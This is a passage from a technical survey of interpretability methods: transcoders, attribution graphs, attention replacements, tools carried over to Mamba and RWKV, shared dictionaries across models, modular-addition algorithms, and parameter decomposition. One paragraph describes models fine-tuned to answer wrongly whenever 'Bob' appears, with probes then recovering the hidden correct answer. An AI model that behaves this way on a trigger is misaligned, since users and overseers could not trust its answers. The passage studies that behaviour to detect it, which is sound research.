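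It is also unclear to what extent transcoders find the MLP's own mechanisms. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for "neuron features", which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of 13 public transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but made up about half of all feature activity. They also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder and the MLP in how the output responds to small changes in the input. The other features agreed poorly with the MLP on this measure. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

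Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only neuron features recur when one retrains the same transcoder from a different random start. Their counts support this better for small dictionaries than for large ones. With 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were neuron features. With a million features, about half were (10,500 of 22,000).

A replacement layer built from the most active neurons and one trained linear map disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. A transcoder can therefore improve on its training objective without getting closer to what the model uses. The results suggest that neurons are better units for decomposition than many researchers assumed, at least in late MLP layers. They don't extend to attention or to a recurrent state, which have no corresponding neurons.

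### Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders

A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ is the list of strengths of the features that read there, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The loss adds the squared errors of all layers to a sparsity penalty:

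$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big)$$

The tanh levels off, so once a feature is strongly active, the penalty barely increases as the feature gets stronger. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the 10-million-feature version replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts.

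The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder is shorter explanations. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. But the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another over several layers, which the merged version leaves out. If the model does strengthen these features layer by layer, the shorter explanation is less accurate.

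The method relies on the residual stream. A feature from layer 2 can contribute to what the MLP in layer 9 writes because both write to the same running sum. In a plain convolutional network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, and the number of filters and positions often changes between layers. One could still train decoders from early features to the outputs of much later layers, but they would represent direct connections that the network doesn't have.

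A crosscoder assumes less about the architecture, because the layers it reads need not share coordinates or have the same width. It does require the researcher to specify which vectors belong together. In a transformer, these are the vectors at the same token. In a convolutional network that shrinks the image, one late position corresponds to a block of earlier ones, so the researcher has to decide how to match them. The residual stream still affects how useful a crosscoder is, because it lets features persist from layer to layer. A network without one would probably have fewer such features to merge.

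### What attribution graphs hold fixed

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt lead to the model's prediction. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all linear routes from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$. These routes run through the residual stream and the outputs of attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

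That sum is exact only because the method holds the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at their values on the prompt. Normalisation divides each vector by its overall size (up to a constant) before a layer reads it. For example, the vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the first number doubles, the length rises to 7.2 and the result is $(0.83, 0.55)$, so strengthening one feature weakens the rest. With the divisor fixed at 5, the result is instead $(1.2, 0.8)$. The graph is therefore correct for the prompt but less reliable for predicting what would happen if a feature changed.

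Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in both the model and the simplified version behind the graph. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The effects differed more in size than in direction, possibly because of the missing normalisation.

Fixed attention patterns cause a more serious problem. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. A well-known explanation is that an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. When the model chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise didn't show how the model identified B as correct. Ameisen and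 colleagues write that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

Later work has somewhat improved the sparse parts of these graphs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares ways of choosing which features may be active, using the replacement score, which is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features and not through error terms. With 360 active features per token, choosing the strongest features across all layers together scored 0.04 higher than choosing a set number in each layer. The score does not measure how the attention patterns arose. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that processes images and text, and again freezes attention and normalisation.

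### Adapting sparse methods to attention

One remedy keeps the attention layer as it is and explains its scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe attention patterns in terms of interactions between features and add this information to attribution graphs. The algebra behind such methods is fairly simple. If features with strengths $f_a$ and directions $d_a$ make up the residual stream at token $i$, and features with strengths $f'_b$ and directions $d_b$ make up the one at token $j$, then

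$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{a,b} f_a f'_b\; d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_b$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, such as "the current token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, so researchers need a way to select the important ones. The sum also explains only the score, which the softmax then normalizes against the scores of all other tokens.

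Another remedy is a replacement layer such as Lorsa, from He and colleagues. Each of its heads $h$ reads along one direction, $w_v^h$, and writes along another, $w_o^h$. Its strength at token $i$ is

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, (w_v^h \cdot x_j)$$

At each token, only the heads with the largest strengths write to the output. Training minimizes the squared error between this output and the original layer's output over 800 million tokens.

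| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query-key patterns per layer | 96 | 256 |

Lorsa's weak point, shown in the last row, is that it splits a layer's attention patterns much more coarsely than the information the layer moves. It has 500 to 1,000 times as many heads as the original layer but only eight times as many attention patterns, because the heads share query and key matrices in groups of 64 or 128. When He and colleagues reduced the dimensions of the queries and keys, performance dropped considerably.

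Lorsa produces parts that make sense as steps of a computation. On "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama-3.1-8B fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number all three respond to.

Most Lorsa heads were never active, a problem that autoencoders on attention outputs share. Lorsa also handles only one layer at a time, and early attempts to find heads that feed the queries or keys of later heads failed. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper reports a first attempt to turn a whole toy transformer into sparse parts, which gave clean circuits. It also describes heads that do induction on characters instead of whole tokens.

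Neuronpedia's more recent *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines transcoder features and Lorsa heads in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and lists the pairs of features that determine where each Lorsa head attends. This fills much of the gap in the earlier graphs, but it requires one dictionary for MLPs, another for attention and a separate procedure for the attention scores.

A method can also change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its attention becomes sparse. On average across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads to cover 90 per cent of the attribution. But the graphs describe the retrained model, which may not compute things the way the original did.

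Methods based on weights also need special treatment for queries and keys. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) scores most connections between parts by how well the direction one part writes matches the direction the next part reads. That doesn't work between a query part and a key part, because neither reads what the other writes. They interact through the attention score, and the score needs a formula specific to each head.

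### Moving a transcoder to other layers

Suppose a researcher has a transcoder that works well on a transformer's MLP layers and wants the same kind of explanation for a convolutional layer, a state space layer and a routed expert layer. The equations to adapt are

$$f_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x_t + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y}_t = W_{\text{dec}}f_t + b_{\text{dec}}$$

**Convolutional layer.** A filter that covers 3 × 3 positions reads nine vectors, so the encoder must read nine as well:

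$$f_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\delta} E_\delta\, x_{p+\delta} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the nine offsets $\delta$ around position $p$, and each offset has its own matrix $E_\delta$. With 64 numbers per position, a feature needs 576 encoder weights instead of 64. The convolution is linear, so the transcoder should also cover the nonlinearity after it. If a second convolution follows, the decoder has to write to neighbouring positions too.

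The loss stays the same, summed over image positions. Attribution would be easier in one respect, because many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, whose divisors no longer depend on the input after training. Overall the change is modest, because every output depends on the same fixed pattern of positions.

**State space layer.** Here the output at token $t$ depends on all earlier inputs. Writing out the recurrence, with a subscript on each quantity that can change from token to token, gives

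$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t\,\bar{A}_t \bar{A}_{t-1}\cdots\bar{A}_{s+1}\,\bar{B}_s\, x_s$$

The factors in front of $x_s$ describe how much of token $s$ remains at token $t$ and how the layer reads it, so they act much like an attention pattern. A researcher could use them to give each feature a weighted view of earlier tokens, similar to that of a Lorsa head. They would then hold the factors fixed on each prompt to get linear edges in a graph. The graph would show what came from an earlier token, but not why the layer kept that information and discarded the rest.

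Alternatively, the transcoder could imitate a single step, reading the old state $h_{t-1}$ together with $x_t$ and predicting the new state and the output. One input would again determine one output, but the transcoder's errors would carry over into the state. If the layer keeps 99 per cent of the state at each step, the same small error at every step builds up to about 100 times its size. The training loss would therefore have to penalize errors over long stretches of text instead of one step at a time.

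**Routed expert layer.** The layer's output for a token is

$$y = \sum_{e \in T(x)} p_e(x)\,E_e(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of experts that the router picks for that token, $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $p_e(x)$ its weight. As with an ordinary MLP, the output depends only on the token's own input, so the researcher could train one transcoder on the whole layer without changing the equations. The trouble is that a tiny change in $x$ can switch the token to another expert and make the output jump. A transcoder with ReLU is continuous and can only approximate such a jump. JumpReLU has jumps of its own, though they would need to fall in the right places. A single transcoder would also hide which expert did what.

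With one transcoder per expert, the router stays in place and each transcoder imitates an ordinary MLP. But in a layer with 64 experts and two active per token, each expert processes on average one token in 32, so the researcher needs far more text to train all the transcoders. A mechanism spread over several experts would appear as separate features in several dictionaries. The graph would also treat the router's choice as fixed, unless the researcher explained it separately.

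Researchers can write down a usable replacement in all three cases, but the features describe different things in each. A convolutional feature describes a patch of an image, a state space feature describes a weighted history, and a feature in an expert's transcoder describes a token only if the router chose that expert. Even if all three methods worked well, their results would not be directly comparable.

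### Where each assumption holds

The table below covers the assumptions about form. Whether features are sparse, and whether they correspond to directions, depends on the particular trained network.

| Method | Main architectural assumption | Families in which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-level analysis | A nonlinearity acts on each number separately | Multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks; the MLP layers of transformers; the experts in mixture-of-experts models. Not attention or a linear recurrent state |
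| Head-level analysis | Heads with query, key, value and output matrices | Transformers, including those with experts; the attention layers of hybrids |
| Sparse autoencoder | A chosen site with one vector per token or position | All five, though the choice of site differs |
| Transcoder | The output at a position depends only on the input at that position | Multilayer perceptrons; the MLP layers of transformers; expert layers, with jumps where the routing changes. Not most convolutional layers or state space layers |
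| Cross-layer transcoder | The transcoder's assumption, plus a running sum that all layers share | Transformers; expert layers with the same reservation; other networks only if they combine position-by-position layers with such a sum |
| Crosscoder | Matching positions in different layers | Multilayer perceptrons, transformers, state space models and mixture-of-experts models; convolutional networks as long as the image keeps its size |
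| Attribution graph with fixed attention | A transcoder for each nonlinear layer, and attention patterns that can stay fixed on a prompt | Transformers, when the choice of where to look is not the main part of the computation |
| Lorsa | Attention computed from queries and keys | Transformers; the attention layers of hybrids |

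## How far do methods and findings carry over from one model family to another?

Researchers have adapted several transformer tools to other model families. Tools that only read or change a vector in the residual stream needed few changes, while tools that describe what happens inside a layer needed new designs. It is less clear how far the findings carry over. Transformers and recurrent models seem to share many features, but few studies have checked whether they compute those features in the same way.

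### Steering, lenses and probes on recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer techniques on Mamba and RWKV, both of which carry a fixed-size state through the text.

Steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, worked on recurrent models without modification. The vector was the difference in average activations between paired multiple-choice prompts, one ending in the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the opposite answer. Steering shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Sycophancy barely changed in either. The larger RWKV model responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently from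 layer to layer.

Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the recurrent state, which has no direct equivalent in a transformer, and steering with the state worked too. Using both vectors together usually helped slightly, but by less than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because a change to the residual stream already changes the state. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) extends steering to other architectures, including Mamba-2 and Hyena, and tunes the steering settings once for each model.

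The second technique was the tuned lens, which turns an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction of the next token:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's unembedding matrix, and training sets $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer. The older logit lens leaves out $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. On three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth, as they do on transformers. Paulo and colleagues explain that the method needs only layers that normalise their input and add their output to a running sum.

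For the third technique, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers on the residual stream, using easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead. On hard questions with "Bob", the better probes still recovered the correct answer from Mamba's activations, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

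Apart from state steering, these techniques work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers. Their success is therefore weak evidence about networks without one.

### A sparse autoencoder for the recurrent state

An ordinary sparse autoencoder runs on Mamba's residual stream just as it does on a transformer's. The recurrent state is harder to handle, because in many newer models it is a matrix. In Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 hybrid models, each token changes the state $S$ by

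$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ determines how much of the old state remains, and the last term adds a new rank-one matrix. At later tokens, the model reads the state with a query, much as in attention.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) makes each dictionary entry a rank-one matrix, so that one entry can stand in for one write. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the state flattened into one long vector might mix several writes in a single entry. The rank-one form also reduces the size of an entry from 16,384 numbers to 256.

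Young tested the entries at 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B by replacing the model's write with the most active entry. In 92.4 per cent of cases, the model's final prediction changed less than when Young deleted the write. At layer 9, the median change in the prediction (KL divergence, where 0 means no change) was 0.40 with the learned entry, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random entry. Deletion is a fairly weak baseline, and a median of 0.40 means the entry did not fully reproduce the write's effect.

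The same test succeeded at 88.1 per cent of positions in Mamba-2-370M, but other results carried over less well. The median cosine similarity between an entry and the closest of the model's own writes was 0.26 in Gated DeltaNet and 0.06 in Mamba-2. For Gated DeltaNet, Young predicted how an inserted entry would change a token's score ($R^2$ of 0.98) by multiplying three quantities: how much of the state had survived, how well the later query matched the entry, and how far the entry pointed towards that token in the output. The formula failed on Mamba-2, as did attempts to steer the model's text by writing to its state. The replacement test also fell to chance in the larger Qwen3.5-4B.

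Even among recurrent models, a tool built around one rule for updating the state works less well on models that use a different rule. It is also doubtful that the autoencoder's entries are parts of the model itself, because fewer than 1 per cent of them reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start.

### Shared dictionaries for vision models

Sparse autoencoders also work on image models. *SPARC* (2025) cites studies that applied them to convolutional networks and vision transformers and found units for colours, textures and parts of objects. Comparing two models takes more work, because units with the same number in separately trained autoencoders need not represent the same thing.

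Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single list of concepts for several models at once. At each training step, they chose a model $i$ at random, encoded its activations $A^{(i)}$ as concept strengths, and used those strengths to reconstruct the activations of every model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \big\|A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\|$$

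where $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder for model $i$ and $D^{(j)}$ the decoder for model $j$. They used 6,144 concepts and the final layers of three image models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT.

More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three models, though not always on the same parts of an image. When a concept was active somewhere in an image in one model, it was active there in all three only 27 to 34 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For the hundred or so most important concepts, the figure was 50 to 80 per cent. Some concepts were specific to one model, such as DINOv2's concepts for lines that converge in perspective.

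Training one dictionary on all three models also affects which concepts the method finds. Only 23 to 38 per cent of the joint concepts closely matched an entry in a dictionary trained on one model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training reveals shared concepts that separate training misses. Some of the unmatched concepts could instead be compromises that exist only because one code had to fit three models. All three networks are vision transformers, so the study is better evidence about different kinds of training than about different families.

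Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, went further and gave the models a common decoder dictionary, plus a private one for each model to cover what the common one misses. A fixed random projection first brings all activations to the same number of dimensions. On the same three models, the common dictionary alone reached an $R^2$ of 0.54, where 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect. Adding the private dictionaries raised this to 0.60. The common dictionary also reached about 0.5 on CLIP, which was not used in training.

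A large dictionary could reconstruct every model well while keeping separate entries for each, so good reconstruction alone doesn't prove that the models share concepts. Zhu and Luo discourage this separation with a loss term that favors using the same entries across models for the same input. As a more direct check of sharing, they used one model's reconstructed features to find the matching features of another. Recall ranged from 0.57 to 0.99. They also ran the method on sets of models that included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

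### Crosscoders between language models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. The models in the first pair are both ordinary transformers with different designs. The second pair is closer to a comparison between families, because GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts transformer and the DeepSeek model is a transformer without experts.

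The models split text into different tokens, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to match up positions that covered the same text. They also reserved part of the dictionary for each model alone, because a standard crosscoder's loss favours shared features. For Llama and Qwen, their crosscoder explained 81.7 per cent of the variance in the activations, the same as a standard one.

To test the shared features, the researchers used them to translate a vector that made Llama sycophantic into Qwen's activations. The translated vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. Among the features assigned to a single model, they found one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not known about the copyright difference before. However, most of the features assigned to one model did not correspond to any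 meaningful difference in behaviour, and some results depended on the training run. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four.

Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that Llama may still have a concept even when the feature for it is exclusive to Qwen. Exclusivity means only that Qwen's direction for the concept has no direct linear counterpart in Llama.

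### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

The most careful comparison across families is by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, a state space model trained on the same text. They then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly:

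$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}(f_i, g_j)$$

where $f_i$ is the list of activations of Pythia feature $i$ over all tokens, and $g_j$ the same for Mamba feature $j$. The average can be compared with what happens when the architecture stays the same:

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Neurons of Pythia and Mamba | close to 0 |
| Autoencoder features of Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
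| Features of two Pythia models trained from different random starts | 0.76 |
| Features of two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with retraining the same architecture. Repeating the comparison with RWKV-169M gave similar but slightly lower results. Matched features tended to sit at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

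However, many of the best matches are weak evidence that two models process language in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that features with a correlation near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark, which a model can detect almost directly from its input. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues corrected for this effect of complexity by comparing each Pythia feature's score in Mamba with its score in the retrained Pythia. For more than 60 per cent of features, the difference was close to zero. This is fairly strong evidence for shared features, although it covers only those that the autoencoders found in small models.

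Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98 per cent of the features in Mamba-130M aligned with a feature in Pythia-70M. They divided the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is, and counted any score above 0.35 as aligned. But every best match scored between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens and score 0.35, they share only about 520 of them.

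Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at the scores, and acknowledge having no chance baseline. Chance alone could produce scores like these if the features are active often enough. For example, a Mamba feature active on 38 per cent of tokens would score 0.38 against a Pythia feature active on all of them, whatever the two features represent. They also suggest that Mamba's limited memory makes it combine unrelated bits of formatting in one feature, but their evidence is a single pair of features. Mamba's dictionary was less than half the size of Pythia's, which might equally explain the mixing.

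### What matching can show

A high correlation shows that the same information is available in both networks on the inputs tested, but showing that either network uses it requires an intervention such as steering or ablation.

Intermediate correlations are harder to interpret. Suppose a feature in one network is active on 1 per cent of tokens, and its best match in the other is active on half of those tokens and on no others. The correlation is about 0.7, close to the average that Wang and colleagues found, although the second feature misses half the cases. A low correlation doesn't show that a concept is absent, because the other network may divide the concept between several features, or the autoencoder may have failed to recover it.

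Even a perfect correlation is compatible with different computations. Take two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that are always 0 or 1, and two small networks that detect when both are on:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1), \qquad g = \tfrac12\big(x + y - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)\big)$$

$f$ and $g$ are equal on all four inputs in the original data, so their correlation on that data is 1. But if both inputs are 0.5, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 0.5. The networks share a feature but compute it by different mechanisms, and the difference appears only on inputs outside the original data.

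Feature matching, including the shared dictionaries for vision models, cannot detect differences of this kind. Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering experiments go further by testing what a feature does to the output, but they don't test how the model computes the feature. Young's replacement test examines the effect of writes within one model at a time. To compare mechanisms, researchers have to trace the steps of a computation in both networks.

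Such comparisons also need a baseline within one family. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that even two-layer transformers that solve a bracket-matching task optimally can have very different attention patterns. A difference between one head in a transformer and one part of a Mamba layer may therefore not be due to the architecture.

### Induction in Mamba

Wang and colleagues traced one mechanism, induction. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, induction predicts B when A appears again. In a transformer, the induction head relies on an earlier head that copies information about A to the position of B. Mamba can also do this task, but it has no attention heads.

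To find out how, they used path patching. They ran Mamba on a text in which another token replaced B, then copied intermediate values from that run into the original run one at a time to see which ones lowered the score for B. Copying the state of layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points on average, depending on how far apart the two As were. Copying the state of any other layer lowered it by at most 2.2 points.

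Before a Mamba layer updates its state, a short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it. In layer 17, this convolution combined A and B one token after B. The pair then entered the layer's state, which carried it forward until A appeared again.

Wang and colleagues conclude that both families implement the same induction algorithm, because each stores a token with the one before it and later looks up the pair. They could not explain why Mamba stores the pair one token late, though they saw the same delay in another task. They also had no numerical measure of how similar the two circuits are. Their conclusion therefore depends on describing the algorithm broadly enough to cover both a pair of attention heads and a convolution followed by a recurrent state.

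### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers disagree more explicitly about which description to use for networks trained on modular addition, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. These networks tend to place the numbers on circles, with number $a$ at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ for some frequency $w$.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes how the "clock" algorithm uses these points. The network adds the two angles using trigonometric identities such as

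$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and then rotates the result back by each possible answer $c$ to see which one fits.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that some networks use a different algorithm, called "pizza". It starts from the midpoint between the two points:

$$\tfrac12(u_a + u_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\big(\cos \tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin \tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)$$

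where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. On a 12-hour clock, four sums with the answer 2 give these midpoints:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 330° and 90° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | none | 0 |

The first three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. The method fails for 10 + 4 because 10 and 4 are opposite points, which cancel out. A network can compensate by using more circles at other frequencies, and *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks often run several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel.

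Networks switched sharply between the two algorithms when the researchers varied network width and attention strength. This makes sense because the clock algorithm has to multiply values that come from the two numbers, and attention multiplies activations, whereas the pizza algorithm starts with an average. So two transformers with slightly different settings can share circular features and still compute the answer differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports the pizza algorithm in a study of how networks learn the task.

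*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that multilayer perceptrons and both kinds of transformer nevertheless share a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8.

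The networks do something similar with clusters of neurons, each tuned to one frequency. In a pizza transformer that adds modulo 59, a cluster with frequency 15 responded similarly to numbers about 59/15, or 3.93, apart. A neuron that was strongly active at one number was therefore also active at the numbers 4 above and below it. Such a cluster can narrow the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and clusters with other spacings narrow that set to one number. The clusters in a clock transformer combined in the same way.

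The two accounts are compatible, because the clock and pizza account describes how a cluster combines the two inputs, while the shared account describes how the clusters together determine the answer. The shared account is more useful for asking whether a multilayer perceptron and a transformer solve the task by the same overall strategy. But to predict where a network is likely to make mistakes, a researcher would need to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza, since a pizza circle gives little information about numbers on nearly opposite sides.

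## How does parameter decomposition avoid choosing architectural units?

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) searches for mechanisms in all of a network's weights together, without first dividing them into neurons, heads or layers. Braun and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and tested it on toy networks. The weights determine how a network computes the features that researchers match between models such as Pythia and Mamba, so splitting the weights should bring researchers closer to the mechanisms than matching features does.

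### Mechanisms as vectors of weights

Consider a network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices. Their entries, written one after another, form a list of eight numbers that describes the whole network. A parameter component is another list of eight numbers, and a decomposition is a set of components that add up to the original list:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the network's own list of parameters and $P_1, \dots, P_C$ are the components. A component's nonzero entries can all belong to one neuron or be spread over both matrices. In a transformer, a single component could combine weights from several heads and layers.

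Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms in the list of the network's weights because training works by adjusting the weights, so whatever the network learned must be there. Since the full list does everything the network does and a list of zeros does nothing, vectors that perform part of the network's computation plausibly lie in between. These vectors, called components, can have a negative entry where the network's weight is positive or zero. Methods that only keep or drop individual weights can't produce such components, so they favour parts that align with neurons.

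Requiring the components to sum to the target network's weights is a weak constraint. Someone could train 99 separate expert networks, each good at one of the target's tasks, and define a hundredth component as the target's weights minus the sum of the experts' weights. The hundred components would sum exactly to the target's weights, and one expert would be enough for each task, but the experts may work quite differently from the target.

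To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues use a strict definition of an unused component. It must be possible to turn the unused components down, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output:

$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c \gamma_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*)$$

where $\gamma_c$ is 1 for the components in use and can take any value from 0 to 1 for the others. The experts fail this test. If one expert is in use and the other 98 are off, for example, leaving the hundredth component on would normally ruin the output. The test also relies on an assumption that Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, which is that a network's real mechanisms combine by simple addition of weights. They regard it as an empirical question whether large networks satisfy this assumption.

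### From description length to three criteria

Many decompositions could still qualify, so APD chooses among them using the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of some data is the shortest. For each input, Braun and colleagues count the bits needed to record which components influenced the output, and how strongly.

Suppose a network has 1,024 components, each a rank-one matrix in a single layer, and recording one component's influence on a given input takes 8 bits. Listing every component's influence takes 8,192 bits. If only five components matter on that input, the description can name those five and record only their influences. Each name takes 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so each component takes 18 bits and the total is 90. The criterion of minimality favors using fewer components per input because this shortens the description.

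Real mechanisms may have a rank higher than one. Two rank-one pieces that always act together take 36 bits as separate components, but only 26 as one rank-two component, because they share a name. However, on inputs that need only one of the two pieces, the merged component still takes 26 bits instead of 18. With these numbers, merging saves bits on average if both pieces are needed in more than 44 per cent of the cases where at least one is.

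The general formula for the length of the description is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of bits per influence and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. The first term penalizes the number of active components. The second penalizes their total rank, which is the criterion of simplicity. The remaining criterion, parameter faithfulness, is a condition on the description and doesn't follow from its length: the components have to sum to the weights, or they would describe some other network.

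The researcher sets the level of detail by choosing $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, everything merges into one component, the network itself. As $\alpha$ grows, the components split until each has rank one.

The argument for the rank term is less convincing than the argument for minimality. It assumes that describing the influence of a rank-two component takes two numbers, but APD computes only one number for each whole component. Rank is still a reasonable measure of how much machinery a component contains.

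### How APD trains its components

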